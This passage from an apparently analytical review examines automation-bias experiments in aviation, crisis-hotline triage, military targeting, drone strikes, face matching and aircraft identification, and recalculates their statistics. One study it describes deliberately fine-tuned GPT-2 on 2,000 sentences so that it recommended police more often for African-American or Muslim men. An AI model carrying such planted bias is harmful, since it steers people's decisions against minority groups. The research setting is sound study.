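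When the aid was accurate, pilots with either display handled the icing better than pilots who had no aid. When it was inaccurate, they did worse. The loss was particularly large with the command display, and also when the type of icing was unfamiliar. The effect of unfamiliar icing fits the disagreement formula, because a pilot facing an unfamiliar condition is less likely to be right alone. That makes deferring to the aid more reasonable, but it also leaves the pilot less able to notice that the aid is wrong.

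Wrong information also did harm, so a status display is only the safer of the two. The radiology residents described earlier likewise made worse choices for patients when a language model's risk estimate was wrong. People can believe a wrong description and then act sensibly on that belief.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) made the comparison in a simulated targeting task, using an aid that supplied either information or a decision, at two levels of reliability. In a separate simulated battlefield task, unreliable aids reduced the accuracy of target choices more when they supported the decision than when they supplied information.

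### Students, experts and the pooled results

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation, including those by Crocoll and Coury, Sarter and Schroeder, and Rovira and colleagues. It ranked the conditions in each experiment by how much the machine did and correlated that ranking with performance. More automation was associated with better performance while the machine worked properly (a correlation of 0.51), but with worse performance when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34).

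Both effects were stronger in six experiments where the aid went from analysing information to selecting an action. The correlation was 0.68 while the machine worked and −0.90 after a breakdown. This seems to confirm that moving from information to recommendation is the dangerous step, but only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown.

A breakdown is also a different problem from a wrong recommendation, because an operator who has to take over from a failed machine knows that something has gone wrong, while a wrong recommendation looks just like a right one. The meta-analysis counted accepting wrong advice as one sign of poor situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what is going on. Situation awareness declined with more automation, but the correlation was weaker (−0.29) and results were inconsistent across experiments. The rankings also recorded only whether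 differences were statistically significant, so a designer can't learn from them how large any of these effects are.

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning object to applying such results to complex workplaces. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and in one of those the task had nothing to do with the participants' expertise. Across the four, the correlation between automation and routine performance was 1 in one experiment, 0 in two and −0.82 in the fourth. In their own experiment, licensed nuclear plant operators worked in a full-scope simulator. Automating more of the procedures made no detectable difference to the operators' routine performance but improved their situation awareness.

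The objection is strong against the promised benefit, which students show much more consistently than experts, but weaker against the harm. Only one of these five experiments measured performance after a breakdown. It tested air traffic controllers and found no effect. Sarter and Schroeder's experiment, which tested professional pilots, had a correlation of 1, meaning that the command group outperformed the status group when the aid was accurate, although the command display also did the most damage when the aid was wrong.

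### A biased adviser on emergency calls

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, isolated the effect of the output's form more clearly. In their online experiment, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts each read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, all about men in a mental-health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. Participants were to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

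The researchers randomly assigned each man's race (white or African-American) and religion (Muslim or not mentioned), so his identity varied between participants while the emergency stayed the same. A difference in how often people called the police therefore could not come from the emergencies themselves.

One group received no advice. The other four saw the output of GPT-2, an early language model. For two of these groups, the researchers had deliberately biased the model by training it further on 2,000 short sentences, which made it much more likely to suggest calling the police for African-American or Muslim men. The other two had an unbiased version. For each version, one group saw recommendations, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help", and the other saw flags, such as "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". A flag appeared exactly where the model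 would have recommended the police, and no flag appeared where it would have recommended medical help.

The table gives odds ratios for calling the police. A value of 1 means identity made no difference. If participants called the police on half of the white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean calling them on 61% of African-American men in the same situations.

| Participants and comparison | No advice | Biased model, recommendation | Biased model, flag |
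|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: African-American or white | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians: Muslim or not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts: African-American or white | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts: Muslim or not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the four disparities in the recommendation column are statistically significant. The unbiased model produced no significant disparity in either form. Clinical experience did not visibly reduce the biased model's effect, although choosing between an ambulance and the police is only partly a clinical judgment.

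Adam and colleagues modelled each group separately, but a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not show that the groups differ. Their confidence intervals allow a rough test of the difference between recommendations and flags. The difference is fairly clear for Muslim men, with p-values of about 0.03 among clinicians and 0.003 among non-experts. For African-American men, the p-values are about 0.25 and 0.07. The evidence that flags kept the bias from affecting decisions is therefore stronger for religion than for race.

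### Why only the recommendations transmitted the bias

Adam and colleagues also estimated how much the model's output affected the decision to call the police, whoever the call was about. These odds ratios compare cases in which the model pointed to the police with cases in which it did not:

| Participants | Recommendation, unbiased model | Recommendation, biased model | Flag, unbiased model | Flag, biased model |
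|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

With the biased model, the gap between recommendations and flags is far too large to put down to chance in either group.

These figures account for the disparities. Suppose that the model points to the police in a share r₁ of calls about Muslim men and a share r₀ of the same calls about other men, and that its output raises the chance of a police call by d. If participants have no bias of their own, then

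disparity = d × (r₁ − r₀).

With r₁ at 70%, r₀ at 30% and d at 25 percentage points, the disparity is 10 points. If d is 2 points, the same model produces a disparity of less than one point. Changing the form of the output reduced d but did not change the bias in the model.

When d is small, good advice also has little effect. Flags had no detectable influence on non-experts even when the model was unbiased, so the display protected them from bad advice by making any advice nearly irrelevant. Clinicians did better, following the unbiased model's flags to some extent and disregarding the biased model's. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model flagged so many calls that its flags came to seem unreasonable. That would mean clinicians were telling good advice from bad, but the difference between 1.57 and 0.87 is borderline (p of about 0.05 by the same rough test).

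The default account probably best explains why the recommendations had more influence than the flags. Participants had the whole call summary in front of them in both conditions, so an unfinished search for evidence is a less likely explanation than it would be in a cockpit. Fear of blame is also unlikely in an online survey. A man can be at some risk of violence without needing the police, so participants could send medical help without contradicting a flag, but doing so after a recommendation to call the police meant overruling the machine. This explanation is a guess, because the experiment did not record people's reasons.

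The recommendations may have had more influence partly because they gave more information. Participants knew to call the police if there was a risk of violence, so a flag suggested the same action as a recommendation to call them. But the flag didn't indicate how high the risk was, while the recommendation implied that it was high enough to act on. Participants in the flag group also saw no message on unflagged calls, while the other groups saw an explicit recommendation to send medical help. A stricter design would tell everyone what level of risk triggers a flag and mark the low-risk calls as well.

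The experiment can't provide an overreliance rate, because nobody established which calls needed the police. It measured disparities rather than errors. Adam and colleagues also acknowledge that they stated race and religion openly, in one case by explaining that a man had drunk no alcohol because he was a practising Muslim. A name or an accent might have brought out prejudice that participants suppressed when the cue was so obvious, so the baseline result is weak evidence that they were unbiased to begin with. The clinician data are probably more reliable than the non-expert data, because the researchers removed only 15 duplicate responses from the clinicians, compared with 2,347 from the non-experts.

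### How accurate a machine must be to justify recommendations

Sarter and Schroeder advise that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. That condition is stricter than necessary, because the benefit of correct recommendations can outweigh the harm from wrong ones. The break-even accuracy depends on how much a correct recommendation helps and how much a wrong one harms.

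Suppose that operators on a yes-or-no task make the following share of correct decisions. The figures are invented, but they have the same pattern as the icing results:

| Display | Correct when the machine is right | Correct when the machine is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 80% | 80% |
| Information | 88% | 70% |
| Recommendation | 96% | 40% |

Compared with information, a recommendation gains G = 8 percentage points when the machine is right and loses L = 30 points when it is wrong. If the machine is right with probability m, the recommendation does better overall when

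m × G > (1 − m) × L,

which rearranges to

m > L / (G + L).

Here the break-even accuracy, at which recommendations and information lead to the same share of correct decisions, is 30/38, or 79%. If the machine is right 90% of the time, operators would make 90.4% of decisions correctly with recommendations and 86.2% with information. If it is right 70% of the time, they would make 79.2% correctly with recommendations and 82.6% with information.

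The same method can be used to compare the information display with no aid. The display gains 8 points when the machine is right and loses 10 when it is wrong, so it breaks even at a machine accuracy of 10/18, or 56%. In this example, operators do best without an aid when the machine's accuracy is below 56%, with information between 56% and 79%, and with recommendations above 79%.

Counting correct decisions treats all mistakes as equally harmful. Suppose a person's mistake does three times as much harm when the machine's output is wrong as when it is right, which might be the case if the machine usually errs by clearing dangerous cases. L then becomes 90, and the break-even accuracy rises to 90/98, or 92%. A machine that is right 90% of the time would then justify only the information display.

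Time works in the other direction. Recommendations can be quicker to use, and the saving comes whether or not the machine is right. If the time saved over 100 decisions is worth as much as avoiding T ordinary mistakes, the condition becomes

m > (L − T) / (G + L).

With T at 2 and the tripled harm, the break-even accuracy falls from 92% to 90%. A few seconds may be worth much more than this in an emergency, which would strengthen the case for recommendations.

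As with the disagreement formula, the accuracy used must be the accuracy for the kind of case in question. Layton and colleagues' program planned sensible routes around a single storm and a poor one through scattered storms, and an average over all flights would hide this difference. An average can also hide differences between groups of people. A model could be right 95% of the time overall, yet only 75% of the time for a minority who make up a tenth of the cases. If mistakes are equally harmful, the model is above the 79% threshold overall but below it for the minority. A designer who looked only at the average would choose recommendations for everyone.

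L may not be fixed either. Operators who seldom see an error may check less often and so catch fewer of the errors that occur. An experiment can test for this by varying reliability, as Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman's did. An experiment that shows every participant frequent errors measures L only for people who have good reason to check the machine's output. If L rose from 30 points to 50 as operators got used to a better machine, the break-even accuracy in the first example would rise from 79% to 86%.

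## Experiments in which a machine labels a person

A label such as "enemy" or "same person" falls between information and a recommendation. It names a category rather than an action, but it works much like advice if an operator's orders tie an action to that category. The flags in Adam and colleagues' hotline experiment were such labels, and they hardly affected how often people called the police. Other researchers have labeled people in a gunner's sights, drone targets and pairs of photographs. Their results range from no detectable effect to participants giving up more than half of the answers that a machine disputed.

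### Cadets deciding whether to shoot

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on "vision AI", software that detects objects on a screen and labels them. The experiments took place in August and September 2024 at the Australian Defence Force Academy with 81 trainee officers, only four of whom had combat experience.

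Each cadet played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team from 500 metres away, with orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Each clip lasted about 20 seconds and showed a stranger who approached or walked past the team and finally produced an object. The cadet either clicked to shoot or let the clip run out. In one series, the stranger wore military or civilian clothes and held a rifle or a camera. In the other, the stranger was a man or a woman and held a gun or a phone. The researchers counted a decision as correct if the cadet shot an armed stranger or spared an unarmed one.

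Each scene came in three versions, with a correct label, a wrong label or no label. The labels imitated those of Athena AI, a commercial product. Every cadet saw 12 clips, six from each series. The first 54 cadets watched clear footage, and the labels made no difference to their decisions. The researchers suspected that the objects had been too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the clips and tested 27 new cadets.

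| Correct decisions | Correct label | No label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear footage, 54 cadets | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| Blurred footage, 27 cadets | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

(The paper attributes these figures to the rifle-and-camera series alone, but they average out to its overall accuracy for both series, 77.6% and 69.4%.)

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues fitted four statistical models, one for each series in each round, and the label had no significant effect in any of them. The object the stranger held mattered far more. When the footage was clear, the stranger wore military clothing and the label was wrong, one model predicted 94% correct decisions if he held a rifle and 32% if he held a camera. According to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Promotion of OP 40*, many cadets shot the man with the long-lens camera, probably because they mistook it for a rifle.

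The cadets therefore erred more often by shooting than by holding fire. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues see a tendency to hesitate instead, because they report 96.1% accuracy in clear clips where the cadet should have held fire and 68.9% where the cadet should have shot. If each kind made up half of the clips, overall accuracy would be 82.5%, not 77.6%. The figures fit much better if they describe the decisions cadets made, with 96.1% of decisions to hold fire and 68.9% of decisions to shoot being correct.

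### How much the null result rules out

The clear round has 216 decisions for each kind of label, and the blurred round has 108. If the decisions were independent, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy between correct and wrong labels would run from −5 to +11 percentage points in the clear round and from −15 to +9 in the blurred round. An 80% chance of detecting a real difference of seven points would require about 140 cadets, so labels may have had a moderate effect that this study was too small to detect.

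In the blurred round, the statistical model oddly predicted more correct decisions with a wrong label (87%) than with no label (70%) for a man in military clothing with a rifle. (With the usual coding, the paper's coefficients give 72% rather than 70%.) These percentages are the model's estimates, not counts of cadets' decisions. The model had no term for the combination of label and object, so it assumed that a label shifted the odds of a correct decision equally for rifles and cameras. The coefficient for having no label has a p-value of about 0.08, and one such value is unsurprising among the eight label coefficients in the four models.

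A further weakness is that the models predicted whether a decision was correct, not whether the cadet fired. Suppose that any label at all, right or wrong, makes cadets readier to shoot:

| Invented figures | Without a label | With any label |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot an armed stranger | 85% | 95% |
| Shoot an unarmed stranger | 35% | 45% |
| Correct decisions, half of each | 75% | 75% |

Ten more unarmed strangers in every hundred would die, but overall accuracy would stay the same. The effects of obeying the labels would not cancel out in this way, because a cadet who believed a wrong label would spare a man with a rifle or shoot a man with a camera, both of which are errors. The null result is evidence against strong obedience, but it provides little information about whether labels changed the response criterion. Repeating the analysis with "shot" as the outcome and an interaction term for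 label and object would help settle this.

The cadets also had good reason to ignore the labels. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues point out in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that the briefing had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong. Half of the labels were wrong, and many cadets said they stopped trusting the system after its first visible mistake. By the disagreement formula, someone who is right 78% of the time should expect a label that is right half the time to be correct in only 22% of their disagreements.

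Dobos and colleagues suggest another reason: people trust their own eyes over an unfamiliar tool, even one they think is probably accurate. The cadets' answers after each clip give this some support, as most were confident in their decisions, including the wrong ones. But more of them felt that the labels had affected them in the blurred round, where 45.2% reported a harmful effect from wrong labels, compared with 34.2% in the clear round. Some of these reports may have reflected irritation at a label the cadets had already decided to reject.

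Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that some of the ethical worry about vision AI is premature. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that trainees do not follow labels indiscriminately when they have 20 seconds to look, know that the labels may be wrong and repeatedly see wrong ones.

### A robot that disagrees

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues found a very large effect in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In their first experiment, 135 undergraduates controlled a simulated armed drone and had to tell enemies from civilian allies at 12 destinations. At each destination, they saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with an ally symbol. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.

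After the participant had answered, a robot gave its own view. It had introduced itself as able to process such images but fallible, though it actually processed nothing. It agreed with half of each participant's answers and disagreed with the other half, regardless of whether they were correct. The participant then answered again, heard the robot's reaction, and either fired a missile or withdrew. Participants did not learn during the task whether any answer was right.

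To get participants to take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. They also explained that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so never firing was also risky.

Participants reversed 58.3% of their identifications when the robot disagreed and 1.2% when it agreed. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but after a disagreement accuracy was only 53.8%. UC Merced's news release, *Study* (2024), gives the accuracy of final choices as about 50%, but that figure covers only the trials in which the robot disagreed. Over all trials, accuracy fell to about 63%.

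These totals also reveal how well people told good advice from bad. Let a be the share of right first answers that participants reversed after a disagreement, and b the share of wrong ones. If first answers were as accurate on these trials as overall, then

0.721 × a + 0.279 × b = 0.583 (all reversals)

0.721 × (1 − a) + 0.279 × b = 0.538 (final accuracy).

Solving the two equations shows that participants gave up 53% of the right answers that the robot disputed (a) and 72% of the wrong ones (b), so they had some sense of when they had made a mistake.

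The second experiment, with 423 American adults online, varied how humanlike the machine was. One group saw an animated humanoid that talked and gestured. Another saw a camera-equipped box that talked in the same way. A third saw the same box, which explained the task aloud but gave its verdicts only as text.

| Machine | Identifications reversed after a disagreement |
|---|---|
| Talking humanoid | 67.9% |
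| Talking box | 68.9% |
| Box with text verdicts | 65.1% |

The two talking machines had a slightly but significantly greater influence than the box with text verdicts. Giving a talking machine a humanlike body did not increase its influence. In the first experiment, projecting the robot instead of having it stand in the room had also made no detectable difference.

In the second experiment, 65.0% of first answers were right, and accuracy after a disagreement was 41.3%. With these figures, the equations above would give reversal rates of 70% for right answers and 62% for wrong ones. These rates do not quite fit the paper's statement that people in both experiments were less likely to reverse right answers than wrong ones, so the breakdown from the first experiment is safer to rely on.

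In both experiments, people were less willing to change "ally" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "ally". The estimated odds of reversing an "enemy" answer were about 1.6 times the odds of reversing an "ally" answer. For the decision about the missile, the ratio was 2.1 in the first experiment and 2.3 in the second. Holbrook and colleagues infer that people may resist bad advice to do harm more than bad advice to hold back. This fits the idea that someone afraid of killing a civilian demands more evidence before answering "target". It fits less well with the moral buffer, which should make a harmful act easier when a machine recommends it. Testing that properly would require a group who decided without a robot.

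### Whether switching was unreasonable

Holbrook and colleagues call this behaviour overtrust, but the participants' choices may have been sensible given what they knew. Someone who is right 72% of the time and believes the robot is right 80% of the time should expect it to be right in about 61% of their disagreements, and so should expect to do better by switching. The robot's real accuracy was 50%, so it was right in only 28% of disagreements.

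Many participants believed the robot was better at the task than they were. In the second experiment, they rated its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have worked out that the robot was faulty, since it disagreed with them half the time. Twelve trials gave them little chance of doing so. Two independent judges with accuracies of 72% and 80% disagree in

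0.72 × 0.20 + 0.28 × 0.80 = 37%

of cases, or about 4.4 times in 12. The robot disagreed six times. A robot that really was 80% accurate would disagree at least that often in about a quarter of such sessions.

People therefore erred mainly in what they assumed about the robot before it had shown any skill. This still counts as automation bias, but the experiment shows how people treat a machine of unknown quality. Unlike the cadets, who had seen their system fail, most of Holbrook's participants had no way of knowing that theirs had failed.

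The study also had no group that answered twice without hearing an opinion in between. Some people who were guessing would probably have changed their answers anyway, and these changes would count as the robot's influence. The 1.2% reversal rate after agreement doesn't measure how often this would happen, because agreement gives people a reason to keep their answer.

### "Same person" and "different people"

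Border guards and police officers often check a face-recognition system's decision by comparing two photographs. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested whether the system's decision changes what the reviewer sees or how much resemblance the reviewer requires before calling two faces a match. They gave paper booklets with 12 difficult pairs of faces to 376 volunteers in Maryland and analysed the answers of the 343 who had judged two pairs of celebrity faces correctly.

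Volunteers rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from "absolutely certain" that it showed different people to "absolutely certain" that it showed the same person. One group saw no labels. The others saw a label on each page, either "same person" on a green background or "different people" on an orange one, which was supposedly the decision of a computer or of another person. Half of these volunteers saw a given pair labelled "same person" and half saw it labelled "different people", so the labels gave no information about the correct answer. Labels attributed to a computer had almost the same effects as labels attributed to a person.

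In signal-detection terms, the matching pairs are the targets.

| | No label | "Same person" | "Different people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 70% | 72% | 66% |
| False alarms | 19% | 25% | 17% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.39 | 1.24 | 1.38 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

The labels changed how much resemblance volunteers required before answering "same person" (the response criterion), but had no detectable effect on how well they told matching faces from mismatched ones (d′). Volunteers required less resemblance when the label read "same person". When it read "different people", d′ was practically the same as with no label. This is evidence against the proposal, from an earlier study by Fysh and Bindemann, that labels distract people from the faces, because distraction should have lowered d′ for both labels.

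Across all pairs, the two labels produced average ratings 0.39 of a point apart. Howard and colleagues describe the shift as a full step on the scale, which holds for answers near the uncertain middle, such as a move from "not sure" to "somewhat certain".

In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) repeated the task with 150 people and covered the lower half of one face in some pairs with a digital mask. The criteria for the two labels differed by 0.21 without masks, almost the same as in the first study, and by 0.45 with masks.

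The masked pairs also give some evidence against the idea that labels only move the criterion. Compared with the label "different people", the label "same person" raised false alarms from 13% to 33% but hits only from 52% to 59%, so d′ fell from 1.19 to 0.67. A rough test based on the published confidence intervals gives a p-value of about 0.03, so the label may have made people worse at telling the faces apart. In a larger second study, in which 334 people judged masked pairs with labels, d′ differed much less between the two labels.

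In that second study, Barragan and colleagues told reviewers that the algorithm was right either 65% or 95% of the time. The criterion shifts were 0.16 and 0.25, both well below the 0.45 in the first study, perhaps because stating an accuracy reminds people that the machine makes mistakes. But nobody in the second study saw masked faces without an accuracy figure, so some other difference between the two studies could explain the drop. A general admission that the machine can be wrong is not enough, because Holbrook's robot made one and people still changed most of the answers it disputed.

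### What separates the results

All these experiments used machine outputs that were right about half of the time, which makes their results easier to compare. The table shows how often people's final answers were correct after a right output and after a wrong one. Matching and non-matching pairs count equally in the face-matching figures.

| Experiment | No output | Right output | Wrong output | Gap in points |
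|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets, clear footage | 78% | 79% | 76% | 3 |
| Cadets, blurred footage | 67% | 69% | 72% | −3 |
| Howard and colleagues, faces | 75% | 78% | 71% | 7 |
| Barragan and colleagues, bare faces | 77% | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| Barragan and colleagues, masked faces | Not tested | 73% | 60% | 13 |
| Holbrook and colleagues, first experiment | 72% (first answers) | 91% | 34% | 57 |

For the robot, the gap equals the reversal rate after disagreement minus the rate after agreement, 58.3 − 1.2. Because there are only two possible answers, anyone who reverses after the robot disagrees switches to its answer, and anyone who reverses after it agrees switches away from its answer.

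The cadets' results in clear footage do not conflict with those for faces, because the interval for the cadets' gap extends up to 11 points and includes the 6 and 7 points found for faces. The robot's influence does need explaining, because it was about eight times as large as that of an ordinary face label.

Part of the explanation is whether people could still see the evidence. Cadets could watch the stranger for the whole clip, and volunteers could study the photographs for as long as they liked. In the drone task, each symbol vanished after 0.65 seconds, and nothing in the unmarked photograph showed which symbol it had carried, so people could not go back and check whether a verdict was wrong. Adding face masks tested this explanation directly, because it hid evidence without changing the task or the labels, and the gap roughly doubled.

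Blurring the cadets' footage lowered accuracy by eight points but, contrary to expectation, did not increase the influence of the labels. The small sample may have hidden an increase. The two groups also differed, since 12 of the 27 cadets in the blurred round were second-year students and the clear round had none.

People may accept a machine's wrong label even when the right answer is easy to see. In parts of *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, the system made errors only on pairs of faces that people judge correctly more than 89% of the time. Participants often left these errors uncorrected, and they also overruled many of the system's correct decisions. Its help made them more accurate than before, but never as accurate as the system alone.

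How sure people feel may therefore matter more than how good their evidence is. The best example is the man with the camera, where clear footage misled most of the cadets but few of them felt any doubt that a correct label could have resolved. In the drone task, average confidence in first answers was only 55 out of 100. It was 66 among participants who kept their answer when the robot disagreed, and 49 among those who gave it up. This is a correlation, but it is the pattern we would see if people followed the disagreement formula.

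The masked faces seem to contradict this, because masks increased the labels' influence without lowering reviewers' confidence. But those reviewers could see the label when they rated their confidence. In Holbrook's first experiment, confidence rose by 16 points when the robot agreed, although its agreement meant nothing. A label that seems to confirm a doubtful match could raise confidence in the same way and hide how unsure the reviewer would have been without it. To test this, reviewers would need to rate their confidence before the label appears.

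The participants also differed. Cadets saw the labelled clips, students and online volunteers did the drone task, and members of the public saw the face pairs. Only giving soldiers and civilians the same task, as *What is Human in Judgment?* does, can show whether military training affected the results. In experiments on approving strikes, such as *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, participants must make a moral judgment about collateral damage as well as identify the target.

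Finally, unlike a label beside an image, the robot openly disputed an answer that the participant had just given and then had them answer again. It repeated its objection if they kept their answer and thanked them if they changed it. The conversation seems to have mattered little, because people still reversed 65.1% of the answers disputed by the box with text verdicts. The remaining possible explanations are the open disagreement and the disappearance of the evidence, which the drone experiments always combined. To separate them, researchers could show some participants the machine's verdict from the start and others the same verdict after a first answer, and keep the evidence on the screen for half of each group.

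## Experiments on the stated source and confidence of the advice

In Howard's face-matching experiment, a label had almost the same effect whether volunteers thought a computer or another person had produced it. But the experiment tested only one task, and the volunteers learned nothing about how good either adviser was. Other researchers give everyone the same advice but tell some people that it comes from an AI and others that it comes from a human, or describe the adviser to some as thoroughly tested and to others as still in training.

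### The nine-country experiment

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. The participants lived in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. They learned to tell the aircraft apart by three features of the wings and tail, practised on five images with feedback, and then judged ten more, each shown for 10 or 7 seconds with some of the aircraft's features partly or completely hidden.

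After most answers, a "team member" offered an identification, and the participant could keep or change the answer. The team member was described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as having either "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or being "still undergoing testing". Horowitz and Kahn chose the source, the stated testing and the correctness of the advice at random in each round, so advisers described as extensively tested were right half the time, like the others. In about one round in nine, the participant received no advice and the first answer stood.

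Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. That figure includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them. Because the advice was right half the time at random, it contradicted half of all answers, however accurate those answers were. If almost nobody switched after agreement, participants changed about 46% of the answers that the adviser disputed, not far below the 58% in Holbrook's first drone experiment.

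It is hard to call this overreliance, because most participants were close to guessing. They correctly identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, and random guessing would average 2.5. By the disagreement formula, someone who is right 53% of the time and believes the adviser is right 80% of the time should expect the adviser to be right in 78% of their disagreements. That person should switch far more often than these participants did.

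Whether the advice came from a human or an AI made little difference by itself. People switched their answers most often when advised by an extensively tested human analyst, but when the adviser was still in training, they switched more often for the AI than for the human. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even an unfinished algorithm to a novice analyst.

One regression in the paper seems to show a clearer preference for AI, with 4.5 percentage points more switching, but most of that gap may come from rounds without advice. Participants received advice in only 80,158 of the regression's 90,160 rounds. The other 10,002 apparently count as rounds in which people did not switch, although they had no chance to. Including them in the comparison group would produce a gap of about 4 points even if people followed AI and human advice equally often.

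Describing the source as extensively tested raised the switch rate by 1.7 points for AI advice and 1.6 points for human advice. These effects are small, though the large number of participants makes them statistically reliable. Harder images raised switching by more than twice as much. For AI advice, the description mainly affected people with above-average trust in AI.

Less skilled people also switched more often. Those who got every practice aircraft wrong switched in over 25% of rounds with AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. The best performers also responded more to how the AI was described, switching about 20% of the time when it was described as extensively tested and 16% when it was not. This is sensible, because they had reasonable answers of their own to give up.

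### A curve relating AI knowledge to reliance

Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in what participants knew about AI. They expected people with no knowledge of AI to reject its advice, people with a little to rely on it too much, and people with a lot to rely on it about the right amount. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding.

To test the idea, they scored each person's AI background from 0 to 1, combining a short quiz with questions about familiarity and experience. They then fitted a curve to the chance p that a person switches after AI advice. If B is the background score, the curve has the form

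ln[p / (1 − p)] = constant + 1.289 × B − 1.547 × B².

The positive term makes switching rise at first and the negative term eventually pulls it down. The peak is at 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or 0.42. With the other characteristics held at their averages, the curve gives these values:

| AI background score | Chance of switching after AI advice |
|---|---|
| 0 (lowest possible) | 20% |
| 0.23 (average) | 24% |
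| 0.42 (peak of the curve) | 25% |
| 0.86 (highest in the summary statistics) | 19% |
| 1 (highest possible) | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn report that the chance drops from 25% to 16%, but the published coefficients give 16% only at a score of 1, which nobody reached. At the highest score in the data, the chance is about the same as at the lowest.

The right-hand side of the curve also depends on few people, because three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, where the curve is still rising. A rise that levels off can also produce a significant squared term, so a stronger test would check separately whether switching declines among the high scorers. Without statistical controls, switching rates peak much earlier, near the average score. There is reasonable evidence for some kind of bend, but its location is uncertain.

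A more basic problem is that a switch rate mixes corrections with new mistakes. In an appendix, Horowitz and Kahn give a more useful figure, the share of switches that replaced a wrong answer with a right one, for people who scored below 60% in practice. It was about 50% among those with little AI background and nearly 70% among those with the most. Indiscriminate switching would produce 50% among people who are close to guessing. Those with the most AI background therefore made better choices about when to switch.

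### West Point cadets and young civilians

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same ten-round task to cadets at the US Military Academy, West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares 236 cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets, 45% of those invited, volunteered from a compulsory international relations course and received a tiny amount of course credit.

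The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials (20 of 516) and the civilians in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). These percentages are much lower than in the drone experiment, where people gave up about half of the right answers that the robot disputed, but the denominators are different. The West Point totals match the number of easier rounds in which people received any AI advice, right or wrong. In about half of those rounds the advice was correct, so people had no wrong advice to follow.

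| Share of trials in which people switched to the AI's wrong answer | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Of all easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Of easier trials with wrong AI advice (statistical model) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Of those in which the first answer was right (rough estimate) | 10% | 35% |

The middle row comes from a model that adjusts for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI. Its 95% intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians. These figures leave out people who had made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its advice, so even they are not quite overreliance rates.

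The last row is the closest to the drone result. Its figures are based on the assumptions that half of the advice was wrong and that people did as well in the easier rounds as in practice, where cadets identified 77% of the aircraft and civilians 52%. If civilians had instead been right 65% of the time in the easier rounds, their figure in that row would fall to about 28%. Either way, the cadets kept far more of their right answers than the civilians, and both groups kept more than the drone participants.

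These figures exclude the five harder rounds, in which one feature was completely hidden. The researchers left them out because people could not check the advice against the image. Excluding them makes the remaining errors easier to interpret but removes the conditions in which advice may have the most influence. In the face-matching experiments, for example, masks roughly doubled the effect of labels by hiding part of the evidence.

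### The apparent aversion to correct advice

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice at nearly the same rate (44.4% and 45.1%). They conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. If that conclusion were right, it would be important evidence that future officers reject good advice.

The count does not support that conclusion. The cadets' 44.4% is 229 of the same 516 trials, but the advice was correct in only about 258 of them, which would mean cadets rejected 89% of the correct advice they received. The researchers define following advice as switching to it, so their count of rejections probably includes all the cases where a cadet had already given the correct answer before the AI did. Those cases would be common, because the cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right.

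Without the agreements, there were perhaps 30 rejections in about 60 disagreements. Cadets may therefore have rejected half of the corrections they needed, but with so few trials the true figure could be quite different.

The same totals give a rough idea of whether the advice helped. If exactly half of it was correct, cadets changed a wrong answer to a right one about 29 times and a right answer to a wrong one 20 times, while civilians made about 78 corrections and 143 new errors. An imbalance of a few trials in the random assignment could erase the cadets' small gain, but not the civilians' loss.

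### What stated testing did to the cadets

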